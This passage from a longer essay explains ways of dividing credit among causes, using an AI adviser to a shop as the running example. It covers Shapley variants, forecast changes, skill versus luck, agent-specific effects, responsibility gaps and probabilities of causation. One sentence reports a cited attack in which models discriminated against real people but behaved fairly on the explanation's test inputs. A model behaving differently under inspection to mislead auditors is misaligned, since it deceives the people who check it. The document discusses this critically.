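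Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values avoid this by including the downstream effects of each intervention. Setting the advice now changes the decision, and the advice and the decision each get half the credit. The method can also separate a cause's direct effect from its indirect effect through other variables, and here all of the AI's credit is indirect.

If ambition led owners both to consult the AI and to go online, and the advice itself had no influence, the causal method instead gives the AI no credit. Heskes and colleagues compare four causal explanations that fit the same data on two variables: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, each affects the other, or both have a common cause. Ordinary Shapley values based on correlation are the same in all four cases, even though changing the first variable would have no effect in some of them.

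Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, extend this approach to real-world outcomes that nobody can recompute at will. Their example is a video streaming company that wants to know how much sales calls, discounts and software bugs affected whether its customers stayed. They call their measure do-Shapley and prove, without fixing the coalition value beforehand, that it is the only one with four properties. But the properties themselves refer to interventions. One requires the shares of any group to approximate the outcome of setting that group's variables. So the theorem is useful if we already want causal shares, but it gives no independent reason to want them.

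We also need to distinguish an outcome from a prediction of it. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), the variables are effects of the outcome but causes of the prediction. Causal Shapley values for the prediction wrongly give one of the variables negative relevance. A model that predicts whether shops survive might rely on a busy website, which could be a result of the shop's health. The website's share of the prediction would then be little evidence of what saved the shop.

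All these methods require causal knowledge. According to *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), causal Shapley values need a partial ordering of causes and effects, while do-Shapley needs the full causal graph. The software paper *shapr* (2025) explains that users of causal Shapley values must also specify where there may be hidden common causes. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that if the graph and data are enough to work out the effect of setting each variable alone, they are enough for every combination. For the shop, that means checking four interventions instead of sixteen combinations.

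### The order of events

Suppose the friend advised the shopkeeper first, then the AI did, then she made up her mind, and finally the bank lent her the money. If we add the causes in this order, the loan gets all the credit, because the shop can't survive until the loan is added. In the reverse order, the AI gets all the credit, because its advice is added just before the friend's.

Neither result is a sensible verdict on the shop, so averaging has some appeal. But in other cases it seems wrong to ignore the order. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop the symmetry axiom and keep the other three. Users can then choose how much weight to give each order, and the shares still add up to the total effect. They suggest two ways to choose the weights. A "distal" approach allows only orders in which causes come before their effects, which favours root causes. A "proximate"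 approach reverses this and favours the most immediate causes.

If the owner's decision simply follows the AI's advice, the distal approach gives all the credit to the AI, and the proximate approach gives all of it to her decision. In the original shop, neither approach changes the shares, because none of the causes produces another. The friend spoke before the AI but didn't cause it to speak. Every order is therefore still allowed, and the AI gets 1/12.

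Frye and colleagues tried the distal approach on a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before eight other inputs, including marital status and education. Sex had a fairly small share under the usual average but the largest under the distal approach. Sex helped to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which received their own credit under the usual average.

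Heskes and colleagues point out that giving up symmetry has a drawback, because a causal link with no effect can then shift all of one factor's credit to another. Suppose a shop survives if it has a website or a market stall but not both, because the owner can't manage the two together. Half of all shops have a website and half have a stall, independently. For a shop that survives with only a website, the website and the absence of a stall get 1/4 each. Now suppose we add an arrow to the model from the website to the stall, even though having a website doesn't change the chance of having a stall. Under the distal approach, the website's share drops to 0 and the absence of a stall gets 1/2.

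*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) argues that a variable should get no credit if it only passes on what it inherited. Under this rule, an owner who always obeys the AI would get no credit for her decision. Jung and colleagues object that the rule violates their version of symmetry, because setting either the advice or the decision would have the same effect on the shop. For advice, it is better to ask whether the owner could have refused. If she considered the advice and might have rejected it, her decision did more than pass it on.

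### Adding the steps in between

Including the owner's decision to go online also affects the AI's share in the full shop. Let the decision depend on her willingness and on at least one adviser, and let survival depend on the decision and the loan. If we count the decision as a fifth player in the causal Shapley calculation, the AI's share falls from 1/12 to 1/30. As Witter and colleagues explain, setting a later variable blocks the influence of earlier variables that act through it. Once we have set the decision to "go online", nobody's advice matters. (This redundancy has a practical benefit, because we need to evaluate only 18 different groups instead of 32.)

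Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object that a cause loses credit in this way simply because the graph includes later steps. They credit the arrows between variables instead of the variables themselves. Their method starts with every variable at its baseline and follows one route at a time through the graph, updating each variable it reaches. When a route reaches the outcome, every arrow along it gets credit for any change in the outcome. The method then averages these credits over the possible orders of routes.

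For the shop with the decision included, the arrows get these amounts:

| Arrow | Credit |
| --- | --- |
| AI's advice to decision | 1/12 |
| Friend's advice to decision | 1/12 |
| Owner's willingness to decision | 5/12 |
| Decision to survival | 7/12 |
| Loan to survival | 5/12 |

The credit entering the decision equals the credit leaving it. Adding up all five numbers would count the credit from the three earlier arrows twice, because the 7/12 already includes it. The total is 1 if we count only the arrows that leave the original four causes, or only those that reach the outcome.

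The AI's share stays at 1/12 however many steps we put between the advice and the outcome. The same method solves the problem with the loan if the bank's payment follows automatically from its approval, because the two steps then lie on one route. It doesn't help if the two steps are independent conditions, such as a loan from a bank and a guarantee from a relative. On a graph shaped like a tree, Shapley Flow gives the final causes their Owen values. The tree determines the groups, so someone still has to decide how to draw it.

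Order can create a deeper problem if it changes what a group of causes is worth. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, note that the same set of AI agents can have different effects depending on the order in which they work. The same could be true of the shop, where advice to go online is worth less if it arrives after the owner has spent the loan on a new shopfront. To calculate a coalition's value, we then have to specify both which causes are present and when each one arrived.

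### Can the choices be justified?

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of the importance of a model's inputs. They argue that both ways of defining a coalition's value have problems. If we account for correlations between inputs, we have to model how all the inputs relate, and we may credit an input that has no effect. If we change inputs independently, we may have to evaluate combinations that never occur. In the shop example, that could mean asking what happens when an unwilling owner goes online. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack in which researchers built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases used for the explanation, so the models appeared fair.

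*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that Shapley values mislead partly because they include groups that should not count. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant input can get credit and a relevant one can get none. An input is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of facts that guarantees the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

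Some of these cases are less damaging than they sound. Suppose a shop survives if the AI advises it or if no harmful rumour spreads, and the advice and the rumour are each equally likely to be present or absent. The AI gives its advice, the rumour spreads, and the shop survives. The advice alone guarantees survival, so the rumour is irrelevant in this sense. Yet the rumour's Shapley share is −1/8, and the advice's is 3/8. A negative share for the rumour seems reasonable if we want to measure how it changed the odds, and would be a mistake only if we wanted to know which facts guaranteed the result. A share of 0 for a fact that helped guarantee the result is harder to defend.

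Kumar and colleagues also question whether an average over every possible contrast is a good explanation. In their example, a beetle's wings grow long only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. People tend to prefer the temperature as the explanation, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Shapley values partly match this preference, giving the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6 if both are present. But Kumar and colleagues object to dividing the result among the causes at all. They add that people can't tell from a large share what to change. For example, a shop's advertising might have helped at its current level even though spending more would hurt.

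Later work answers some of this criticism. Causal Shapley values stop the badge from getting credit, and Shapley Flow stops extra steps along a route from reducing the AI's share. Asymmetric Shapley values can handle the copied input if we know which variable is the copy, because the copy comes after the original and so gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues accept this last point, but they see a serious limitation in how heavily the shares depend on how much causal knowledge we include. None of these methods shows that a jointly produced result has to be divided.

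If we do want to divide it, our purpose can settle several of the choices. Bucur (2025) recommends intervention for explaining the process that produced the data. We want intervention for the shop because we are asking what saved it, not how to predict its survival. The purpose also determines whether to compare the AI with silence, an ordinary adviser or a careful one. It can also narrow down the players. If we are dividing a bonus, the players should be people or companies who could receive part of it, so the bank is one player no matter how many forms it fills in.

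Other choices remain conventional, because wanting to reward whoever saved the shop doesn't settle whether to include the landlord, whether to group the advisers, or why every order should count equally. Jiang and colleagues face a similar problem when they use a language model to map how AI agents built on each other's work. They prove that the shares are unique once the map is fixed, but they don't claim that there is one correct map. In their experiments, different analysts' maps led to similar shares. We can check the shop example the same way, by calculating the AI's share under each reasonable description. If we disagree only about whether the loan is one cause or two and whether the advisers form a group, the share ranges from 1/20 to 1/6, which is more informative than 1/12 alone. A contract that needed a single figure would have to specify the causes and groups before anyone knew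 which description would pay them more.

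## What happens to credit when the result comes much later?

The result came two years after the advice, but the shop equation treats the advice, the loan and the survival as if they happened at once. Over such a period, people make further decisions, some in response to the advice, and chance events such as a flood or a new competitor help or hurt the shop. The longer the shop trades, the more things it has needed to stay open.

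These extra needs shrink a Shapley share quickly. Suppose the shop needed something different in each of the 24 months, such as a renewed lease or a repaired delivery van. If we count each as a separate cause, the AI's share falls from 1/12 to 1/756. Its degree of responsibility stays at 1/2, because the advice would still have been decisive if the friend had stayed silent and nothing else had changed. Neither number reflects the order of events or how later decisions responded to the advice.

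### Crediting changes in the forecast

Another approach is to forecast the shop's chance of survival after each event, and credit the event with the change. Here is an example that leaves the friend out:

| Event | Chance of survival afterwards | Credit in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 20% | – |
| The AI gives its advice | 26% | 6 |
| The owner decides to go online | 40% | 14 |
| The bank lends | 70% | 30 |
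| Two years pass and the shop is still trading | 100% | 30 |

The credits add up to 80 points, the difference between the first forecast and the result. They always add up to this difference, because every forecast in the middle is added once and subtracted once. So the method satisfies efficiency using only the order in which things happened, without averaging over orders.

The advice also keeps its 6 points however many months we count separately, since the months only divide up the last 30 points. It keeps them even if the shop closes, which would make the last row −70 and the total −20.

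A drawback of using the actual order is that an adviser can gain credit just by speaking first. If the friend had given the same advice a day earlier, her words would have moved the forecast, and the AI's would have moved it much less or not at all.

A worse problem is that a forecast can change because the forecaster learns something, even when the shop's prospects haven't changed. Suppose the AI has read the shop's accounts and the forecaster hasn't. The AI recommends going online to every shop with healthy accounts and to no others. Half of all shops have healthy accounts, and 26% of those survive, compared with 14% of the rest. The forecaster starts at 20% and moves to 26% on hearing the recommendation, so the AI gets 6 points of credit even if every owner ignores its advice.

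### Skill and luck

Reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding good results, has a way to fix this. It describes a situation as a state, and an agent's habits as a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The advantage of an action is then:

advantage = expected result after the action − average expected result from the same state

The average is over the actions the policy might take. In the accounts example, the state includes the accounts. A shop with healthy accounts has a 26% chance of survival both before and after a recommendation that everyone ignores, so the recommendation's advantage is 0.

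Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, use advantages to separate what an agent achieved from what happened to it. They treat chance as an imaginary agent called nature, which picks the next state after each action. Every change in the forecast then has two parts. The agent's action moves the forecast from the average to what we should expect after that action, and nature's move takes it from there to the forecast in the state that actually follows. When we add these up over the whole story, we get:

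result = average result from the starting state + skill + luck

Skill is the sum of the agent's advantages, and luck is the sum of nature's advantages. Pan and Schölkopf give the example of two people who buy lottery tickets and choose their own numbers, and one of them wins a million dollars. Both choices had the same expected value, so the winner's choice had no advantage and the prize was all luck. Yet the winner's choice of numbers was a but-for cause of the win, with a degree of responsibility of 1.

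The amount of luck depends on whom we treat as agents. If the AI is the only agent in the shop example, its skill accounts for 6 points and the other 74 are luck. If the owner and the bank are also agents, their 14 and 30 points no longer count as luck, which leaves 30 points of luck.

The 6 points also depend on what the AI usually does. They would be right if it gave this advice half the time and otherwise said something that left the shop with a 14% chance. If it always gave this advice, the average from the starting state would already be 26%, and its skill would be 0. As with the rule about normality, an adviser gets less credit for good advice if it gives that advice reliably.

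We can use a policy other than the AI's own as the standard, because Pan and Schölkopf's equation holds for any sequence of events and any comparison policy. If the standard is an ordinary adviser whose clients have a 20% chance on average, the dependable AI gets 6 points every time. If nobody else's policy changes, the AI's expected credit equals its expected result minus the ordinary adviser's. Better advice therefore gets more credit on average, which is a strong point in favour of this method.

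It still requires good forecasts for every state. Pan and Schölkopf estimate the split from records of past behaviour, even if the agents in those records followed a different policy. But their solution is unique only if the records have some chance of including every possible transition from one state to the next. For the shop, we need records of owners who got no advice, ignored advice, or went online without a loan.

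Recording the intermediate steps lets us learn more from the same data. In one of Pan and Schölkopf's toy examples, two starting states lead to the same third state. A method that uses this connection learns the value of a starting state faster than one that only averages the final results. Similarly, data from any shop with a new website and a loan can help us estimate the 70% in the table, regardless of who advised its owner.

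### Following one decision through its consequences

The owner's decision received 14 points, but without the AI she might never have considered going online. We can find everything that followed from the advice by changing the advice and tracing the consequences.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) warn in *Agent-Specific Effects* that the total effect of such a change can be misleading. In their main example, an AI suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override it. A different suggestion might have saved the patient only because the clinician would have rejected it. Likewise, suppose the AI gave the shopkeeper dull advice and the shop closed. Absurd advice might have saved the shop by alarming her into hiring a good accountant. The absurd advice would then have a large total effect even though it wasn't better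 advice.

The proposed solution is to measure how much of the effect passes through particular people. We keep the AI's original advice but have the owner act as she would have after the absurd advice. She then hires the accountant and the shop survives, so the whole effect passes through her reaction.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, develop this into a full breakdown of an effect. They use a simulated patient whose treatment failed. At step 10, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the treatment would have succeeded with 82% probability. We can reach this figure in two moves:

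| Treatment at step 10 | Later choices of the clinician and the AI | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ventilation | What they actually did | 0% |
| Ventilation | What they would have done after vasopressors | About 37% |
| Vasopressors | What they would have done after vasopressors | About 82% |

The first move shows that 45.6% of the total effect passes through later choices. The second shows that the remaining 54.4% passes through the patient's condition.

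Changing the patient's condition first and the later choices second would be equally valid, and could give different percentages. Suppose a shop closed after the AI recommended a poor supplier. A better supplier would have sent good stock, and the owner would then have advertised it. The shop needed both the good stock and the advertising to stay open. If we change the advertising first, the shop still closes because the stock is poor, so all of the effect is attributed to the stock. Changing the stock first instead attributes all of the effect to the advertising. The 45.6% therefore depends partly on the order that Triantafyllou and colleagues chose.

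The second level of the breakdown divides each part further. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the effect of later choices. A group's coalition value is the effect if only its members respond to the change and everyone else repeats what they actually did. In the sepsis case, the AI's responses account for about 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's for about 19.1%.

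To divide the effect of the patient's condition among the steps, they measure how much knowing what chance did at each step would reduce our uncertainty about this part of the effect. This method assigns almost all of it to step 13. That shows when the outcome became predictable, which isn't the same as when the most important thing happened. In their other experiment, an agent crosses four squares with the same average penalty, but the earlier squares get higher scores because their penalties vary more.

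In that experiment, a language model plans deliveries for two agents on a grid. The researchers forced one agent to pick up a green object instead of a pink one. The planner responded by sending that agent to a different destination, but the planner's share of the effect was zero because the planner can't move anything itself. When the researchers changed the planner's instruction instead, the total effect was the same, and all of it passed through the agent that carried the object.

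The planner is in much the same position as the shopkeeper's AI. Under this division, someone who responds to events only by giving advice always gets 0, and whoever carries out the advice gets the credit. This is acceptable if we want to know whose actions an effect passed through, but it can't be a rule for crediting advisers. The sepsis AI avoids the problem only because its recommended treatment goes ahead unless the clinician steps in.

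In a larger test, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. The Shapley shares always added up to the combined effect through the clinician and the AI, while the separate effects through each did not, with gaps of up to 95%. The clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician trusted it completely. For another set of 437 actions, a few moments usually accounted for most of the effect on the patient's condition.

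All of this rests on two assumptions about chance. One is that the random influences on different events are independent, so no hidden factor affects both the clinician's choices and the patient's recovery. The other, noise monotonicity, is that each variable's possible values have a fixed order in which a higher random draw never produces a lower value. Observation alone can't confirm the second assumption, because models that fit the same records can give different predictions of what would have happened otherwise. The researchers repeated the sepsis tests with five other orderings and reached similar conclusions. On the grid, where they could calculate the true values, their estimates matched those values within the margin of error. But the patients were simulated, and the main test included only actions with very large effects, so its averages don't describe typical decisions.

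### What counts as a cause in a chain of decisions?

In their earlier paper on responsibility, Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that definitions of actual causation don't sufficiently account for why people make their later decisions. Their examples involve assassins but are easy to adapt.

Suppose the AI recommends a dishonest supplier in January, the owner signs up, and the shop closes. If the AI had said nothing in January, it would have made the same recommendation in February, so removing the January message alone wouldn't have saved the shop. The but-for test therefore counts the January message and the February silence together as a cause, which is odd, since the AI was silent in February only because it had already made the recommendation.

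Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when acting in the altered story. Without the January message, the AI would have known in February that it hadn't yet made its recommendation. So we can hold the February silence fixed, but it isn't part of the cause, and the January message is a cause by itself. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives the same result.

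The modified definition goes wrong in another case. Suppose the AI recommends a better lock for the front door, and a thief who sees the new lock breaks in at the back. If the AI had recommended a lock for the back door, he would have come in at the front. The definition lets us hold fixed that the thief went to the back, where a lock would have stopped him. It therefore counts the AI's recommendation as a cause of the burglary, even though no recommendation of a single lock could have prevented it.

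To avoid this, Triantafyllou and colleagues require the cause and the frozen variables, taken together, to contain nothing unnecessary. The thief's choice of door is a cause by itself, so we can't combine it with the AI's recommendation to form another cause. Considering what is normal doesn't help, because it is abnormal for the thief to attack the locked door, and if we exclude that possibility, the modified definition finds no cause of the burglary.

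Their new definition starts with a but-for cause made of one or more actions, which it then divides into two groups. The actions that the agents would have taken with the same information are the cause, and those where the information would have been different are the conditions under which the first group is a cause.

This works for the thief but poorly for the letter that the owner never opened. The AI's advice and the letter are jointly a but-for cause, and the AI and the friend would have had the same information when they acted. This approach therefore implies that the unopened letter is part of a cause of the shop's survival, though it also implies, more plausibly, that the AI's advice was a cause by itself.

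The researchers tested the definitions on a card game for two teams of two, where they could try every alternative play. In six-round games, each team makes 12 plays. In at least half of the games that one team failed to win, the modified definition wrongly included two or more of its plays in a cause, judged by the requirement about information. When the researchers corrected such errors, the largest total change they found in the players' degrees of responsibility was 50–112%, depending on how they calculated the degrees and which error they corrected. Some methods were much more stable. For example, Chockler and Halpern's measure changed in only one of 250 games when the researchers removed causes that contained something unnecessary.

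The result of even a short chain of events can have many explanations. One five-round game ended in a 0–0 draw, and the researchers found 19 combinations of changes and conditions that would each have turned it into a win. They knew every player's policy and every random event, which nobody knows for a real shop.

### When nobody could have guaranteed success

We can ask what each person could have guaranteed, instead of what would have happened. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study a strict standard of this kind, under which someone is responsible for a bad outcome only if they could have taken an action that would have prevented it no matter what anyone did afterwards.

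Suppose there is no friend, and the shop survives only if the AI gives good advice, the owner then acts on it, and the bank then lends. If the bank refuses, it is responsible for the closure, because lending would have saved the shop. If the owner ignores good advice, nobody is responsible. She couldn't have guaranteed the shop's survival, because the bank might still have refused. Nobody is responsible if the AI gives bad advice either, because the owner might have ignored good advice, or the bank might have refused to lend. Jiang and Naumov call this absence of a responsible party a responsibility gap.

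The opposite problem, diffusion, occurs when more than one party is responsible. If a fraud needs the AI to recommend a supplier, the owner to sign the contract and the bank to send the money, any of the three could have stopped it, so all three are responsible. The standard therefore treats an adviser harshly if its help was necessary for harm, but very leniently if it fails to help.

Changing the order of decisions sometimes fixes these problems. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team of one woman and two men that is disqualified unless the woman and at least one of the men wear the same colour. If they all choose independently, nobody can guarantee a match. If the woman chooses first, either man can match her, so both men are responsible for a failure. If she chooses last, she alone is responsible.

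But the order of decisions doesn't help when success needs everyone's agreement. In many American states, a prisoner is spared execution only if both the clemency board and the governor agree to it. If the first to decide says no, neither could have guaranteed a reprieve, whichever goes first. Jiang and Naumov also cite Naumov and Tao, who proved that when everyone knows what has happened so far, gaps disappear completely only if, however events unfold, one person at some point can guarantee either outcome. Someone who can only give advice never has that power.

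In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) try to close the gap by asking who is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. If the owner ignores good advice, she is responsible in this second-order sense, because going online would have guaranteed that either the shop survived or the bank was to blame. If the AI gives bad advice, nobody has second-order responsibility, and the AI has third-order responsibility for that.

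They prove that if a fixed number of agents each act once, in turn, at least one of them is always responsible at an order no higher than the number of agents. They prefer this to blaming a whole group because it picks out individuals. But in our example, the first adviser in a chain of three has only third-order responsibility, and in a similar chain of ten it would be tenth-order. It is hard to see how anyone should use this difference, since the bad advice is the same in both chains.

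The standard is also hard to apply to good outcomes. If credit for the shop's survival goes to those who could have guaranteed that it closed, then in the original example the owner and the bank get credit but neither adviser does, just as under the but-for test. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) includes a case in which the President authorises a nuclear launch and at least one officer doesn't turn the key. Under this standard, nobody is responsible for the launch not happening, so an officer who refused to turn the key would get no credit for it.

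### Does the owner's choice end the adviser's credit?

The owner's freedom to ignore the AI does not by itself end the AI's credit for the survival. Advice works only through the choices of the person who receives it, so if a free choice always ended the adviser's credit, no adviser could ever earn any.

Her choice should still affect how much credit the AI gets. In the forecast table, the advice is worth 6 points partly because she might not have followed it. If she had been certain to follow it, the forecast would have risen from 20% to 40% when the AI gave its advice. The AI would get 20 points and her decision none, although the advice and the result would be the same. Measuring credit by forecast changes therefore gives an adviser more credit for clients who don't think for themselves. We could prevent this by calculating the forecasts for an owner who weighs advice with ordinary care.

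An owner's choice can also improve the expected result, as when the stronger businesses in the Kenyan trial adapted the advice they got. If the forecast rises again because the owner improved on the advice, she gets the credit for that increase.

Credit also depends on what the adviser could foresee. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician in the sepsis case might be expected to know how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar version of the AI would respond to it. They would then give the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10, leaving out the 26.5% that passed through the AI's responses. By the same reasoning, the shopkeeper's AI should get credit for effects that pass through her predictable reactions, such as building the website it recommended, but not if its absurd advice happens to send her to a good accountant. Foreseeability seems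 a better test than whether her choice was free.

### The actual result or the expected one?

The forecast method gives the AI 6 points whether the shop survives or closes. Most of the other rules credit it only if the shop survives. The expected result is the better basis for judging the adviser. The AI couldn't control what happened in the following two years, and an owner choosing an adviser wants to know how good its advice is likely to be, which a single lucky result doesn't show.

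But the expected result can leave out how much the advice ended up mattering, which people want an explanation to include. Suppose a flood closes the street in the second year. Nearly every shop without a website fails, while this one's chance of survival falls only from 70% to 60%, and it survives. The flood gets −10 points, the rest of the two years gets +40, and the advice still gets 6. Those 6 points should already include the small chance that a flood would make a website necessary. Yet anyone explaining what saved this shop would mention the website, and the advice behind it deserves more than 6 points in that explanation. The 6 points measure how good the advice was when the AI gave it, but the flood made it matter much more than expected.

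Expected results also depend on a forecaster, and an AI company has an interest in a high forecast after its own advice. We need actual results to check the forecasts. If the forecast chance of survival after the advice is 26%, about 26 out of 100 such shops should survive. But even if that forecast is right, the number of survivors will typically differ from 26 by about four, so 26% is hard to distinguish from 20%. With 1,000 shops, the typical difference is about 1.4 percentage points, and we could tell them apart.

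A forecast can pass this check even if the advice does nothing. In the earlier example with the accounts, 26% of the shops that got the recommendation survived, as the forecaster said. To tell whether the advice made any difference, we also need to know how many of those shops would have survived without it.

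## Can the advice's part be known when events cannot be re-run?

A randomised trial can show how many shops would have survived without the advice. Suppose we give AI advice to a randomly chosen half of a very large group of shopkeepers. Two years later, 30% of the advised shops are still trading, compared with 20% of the rest. The advice therefore raised survival by 10 percentage points on average.

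A trial's average result can't show whether the advice made the difference in a single case. If a shopkeeper was in the advised half and her shop survived, we saw only what happened to her with the advice. Even a larger trial wouldn't show what would have happened to her without it.

At best, we can learn the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) shows what we can learn about this probability from different kinds of data.

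### The range that a trial allows

Out of every 100 shops, some survive only with the advice, some survive only without it, some survive either way, and the rest close either way. With the advice, 30 survive: the shops it helps and the shops that survive either way. Without it, 20 survive: the shops it would have harmed and, again, the shops that survive either way. The last group is in both totals, so the advice must help 10 more shops than it harms. Here are the two extremes:

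| Type of shop | Fewest helped | Most helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survives only with the advice | 10 | 30 |
| Survives only without the advice | 0 | 20 |
| Survives either way | 20 | 0 |
| Closes either way | 70 | 50 |

The two columns describe very different advice, but both kinds would produce the same trial results. If the advice never harms anyone, 10 of the 30 surviving shops needed it. At the other extreme, all 30 needed it, but the same advice would ruin 20 shops that would have survived without it. The probability of necessity for our shopkeeper is therefore between 1/3 and 1.

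In general, if p₁ is the success rate with the advice and p₀ is the rate without it:

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − p₀)/p₁

If the left side is negative we use 0, and if the right side is above 1 we use 1. Tian and Pearl prove that the success rates alone can't give a narrower range, however large the trial.

The range is narrower when most people succeed anyway. If 95% of shops survive with the advice and 90% without it, the probability that a surviving shop needed the advice is 5–11%. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures*, cite a similar finding about job training. The training raised incomes on average, but most trainees who later earned a high income would probably have done so without it.

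A probability of necessity of 1/3 means there is a one-in-three chance that the advice was a but-for cause of the shop's survival, not that the AI gets a third of the credit. These probabilities don't add up to a fixed total. In the earlier example with a 70% chance that the owner would have acted on her friend's word alone, they are 30% for the AI, 0 for the friend, and 100% each for the owner's willingness and the loan.

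### Can we assume that advice never harms?

If the advice never closes a shop that would otherwise have survived, the probability of necessity equals its lower limit, which is 1/3 in our trial. We made the same assumption in the earlier example with survival rates of 60% and 50%, and got 1/6. Without it, the probability in that example could be as high as 5/6.

Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2016), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, warn that answers about single cases are typically sensitive to arbitrary, untestable assumptions. Data can sometimes refute the assumption of no harm, but can't confirm it. That assumption may be reasonable for asbestos, which is unlikely to prevent anyone's cancer. It looks doubtful for AI advice, since the assistant in the Kenyan trial hurt owners whose businesses were already doing poorly.

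Suppose half of the shops in our own trial were strong at the start and half were weak. These figures are for every 100 shops:

| Shops | Survive with advice | Survive without advice | Helped, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 strong | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 50 weak | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| All 100 | 30 | 20 | 15 |

The totals are the same as before, but we now know that the advice helped at least 15 of the 30 survivors. The probability of necessity for a random survivor is therefore at least 1/2. The cautious-sounding assumption that the advice never harms would have given 1/3, which is too low because harm to the weak shops offset some of the help to the strong ones in the totals.

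*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) uses measured characteristics in this way to get narrower limits than Tian and Pearl's. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the limits using partial knowledge of how the variables affect each other. For advice, the most useful characteristic to measure is probably the owner's plan before she asked. An AI could ask for her plan before advising her, and the record would then show whether she already planned to go online.

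The trial's analyst should choose the groups before seeing the results. The calculation counts every rise in survival as help and every fall as 0, so dividing the shops into many small groups will make the advice look necessary more often through random variation alone.

### A real trial

The limits above need a yes-or-no outcome, but the Kenyan trial measured amounts of revenue and profit. We could choose a threshold, such as a certain level of profit, and count how many owners in each group reached it. The researchers detected no average effect. If the share reaching the threshold was also the same in both groups, say 20%, the probability of necessity for a successful owner with the assistant could be anything from 0 to 1, because the assistant may have helped nobody or helped as many owners as it harmed.

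Even with a clear effect, a trial of that size would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose 96 of 320 owners succeeded with the assistant and 64 of 320 without it. Those are our rates of 30% and 20%, but with so few owners, the 95% confidence interval for the lower limit of 1/3 runs from about 12% to 49%. A larger trial would narrow that interval, but it wouldn't close the gap between the lower limit of 1/3 and the upper limit of 1.

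### People who look for advice

The limits apply to people who were given the advice at random. Most people who use an AI chose to, and Tian and Pearl show that a trial alone puts no limits on the probability of necessity for them. The owners who look for advice could be exactly the ones who would have succeeded anyway. Records of who chose the advice and how they did put no limits on that probability either, but combining them with the trial often does.

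Two hypothetical towns have 200 shops each. Half the owners in each town look for AI advice and get it, and the other half go without. Our trial's results hold for both towns, so 20% of the shops in each, or 40, would survive if nobody had the advice. The owners who look for advice are the ambitious ones in the first town and the ones in trouble in the second.

| | Ambitious owners seek advice | Struggling owners seek advice |
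| --- | --- | --- |
| Survivors among the 100 with advice | 50 | 24 |
| Survivors among the 100 without advice | 10 | 36 |
| Advised shops that would have survived anyway | 30 | 4 |
| Advised survivors who needed the advice | At least 20 of 50 | At least 20 of 24 |

We get the third row by subtraction. In the first town, 40 shops would survive without the advice, and 10 of these belong to owners who didn't ask for it, so the other 30 belong to owners who did. At most 30 of the 50 advised survivors would have survived anyway, so the probability of necessity is at least 40%. In the second town, the same reasoning gives at least 83%. Both probabilities could be as high as 100%, but if the advice never harms anyone, they equal their lower limits.

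Simply comparing the two groups of owners would have been badly misleading. In the first town, comparing survival rates of 50% and 10% gives a lower limit of 80% for the probability of necessity, twice the true lower limit. In the second, the advised shops did worse than the others, so the advice looks useless or harmful, although most of the advised survivors needed it. These errors come from confounding, since the owners' ambition or trouble affects both whether they seek advice and whether their shops survive. An AI company that advertises how well its users do is making this simple comparison, or something weaker if it has no data on other shops.

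Tian and Pearl give a more extreme example, using invented figures. In a drug trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it, which suggests that the drug was responsible for at least 12.5% of the deaths among its users. But among patients who chose for themselves whether to take it, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. The trial's death rate without the drug implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken it. The non-users account for all 28, so neither of the two users who died would have died without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

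This method works only if the trial and the records describe the same population. Sometimes a mismatch is visible in the figures. If the trial had found a survival rate of 15% without advice, only 30 shops in the second town could have survived without it, but 36 did. The method also assumes that advice works the same whether an owner asked for it or a researcher assigned it to her. This is less obvious for advice than for a drug, because owners who asked may be readier to follow it. A trial that offers the AI and lets owners decide whether to use it would answer a different question.

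### Using a record of the steps in between

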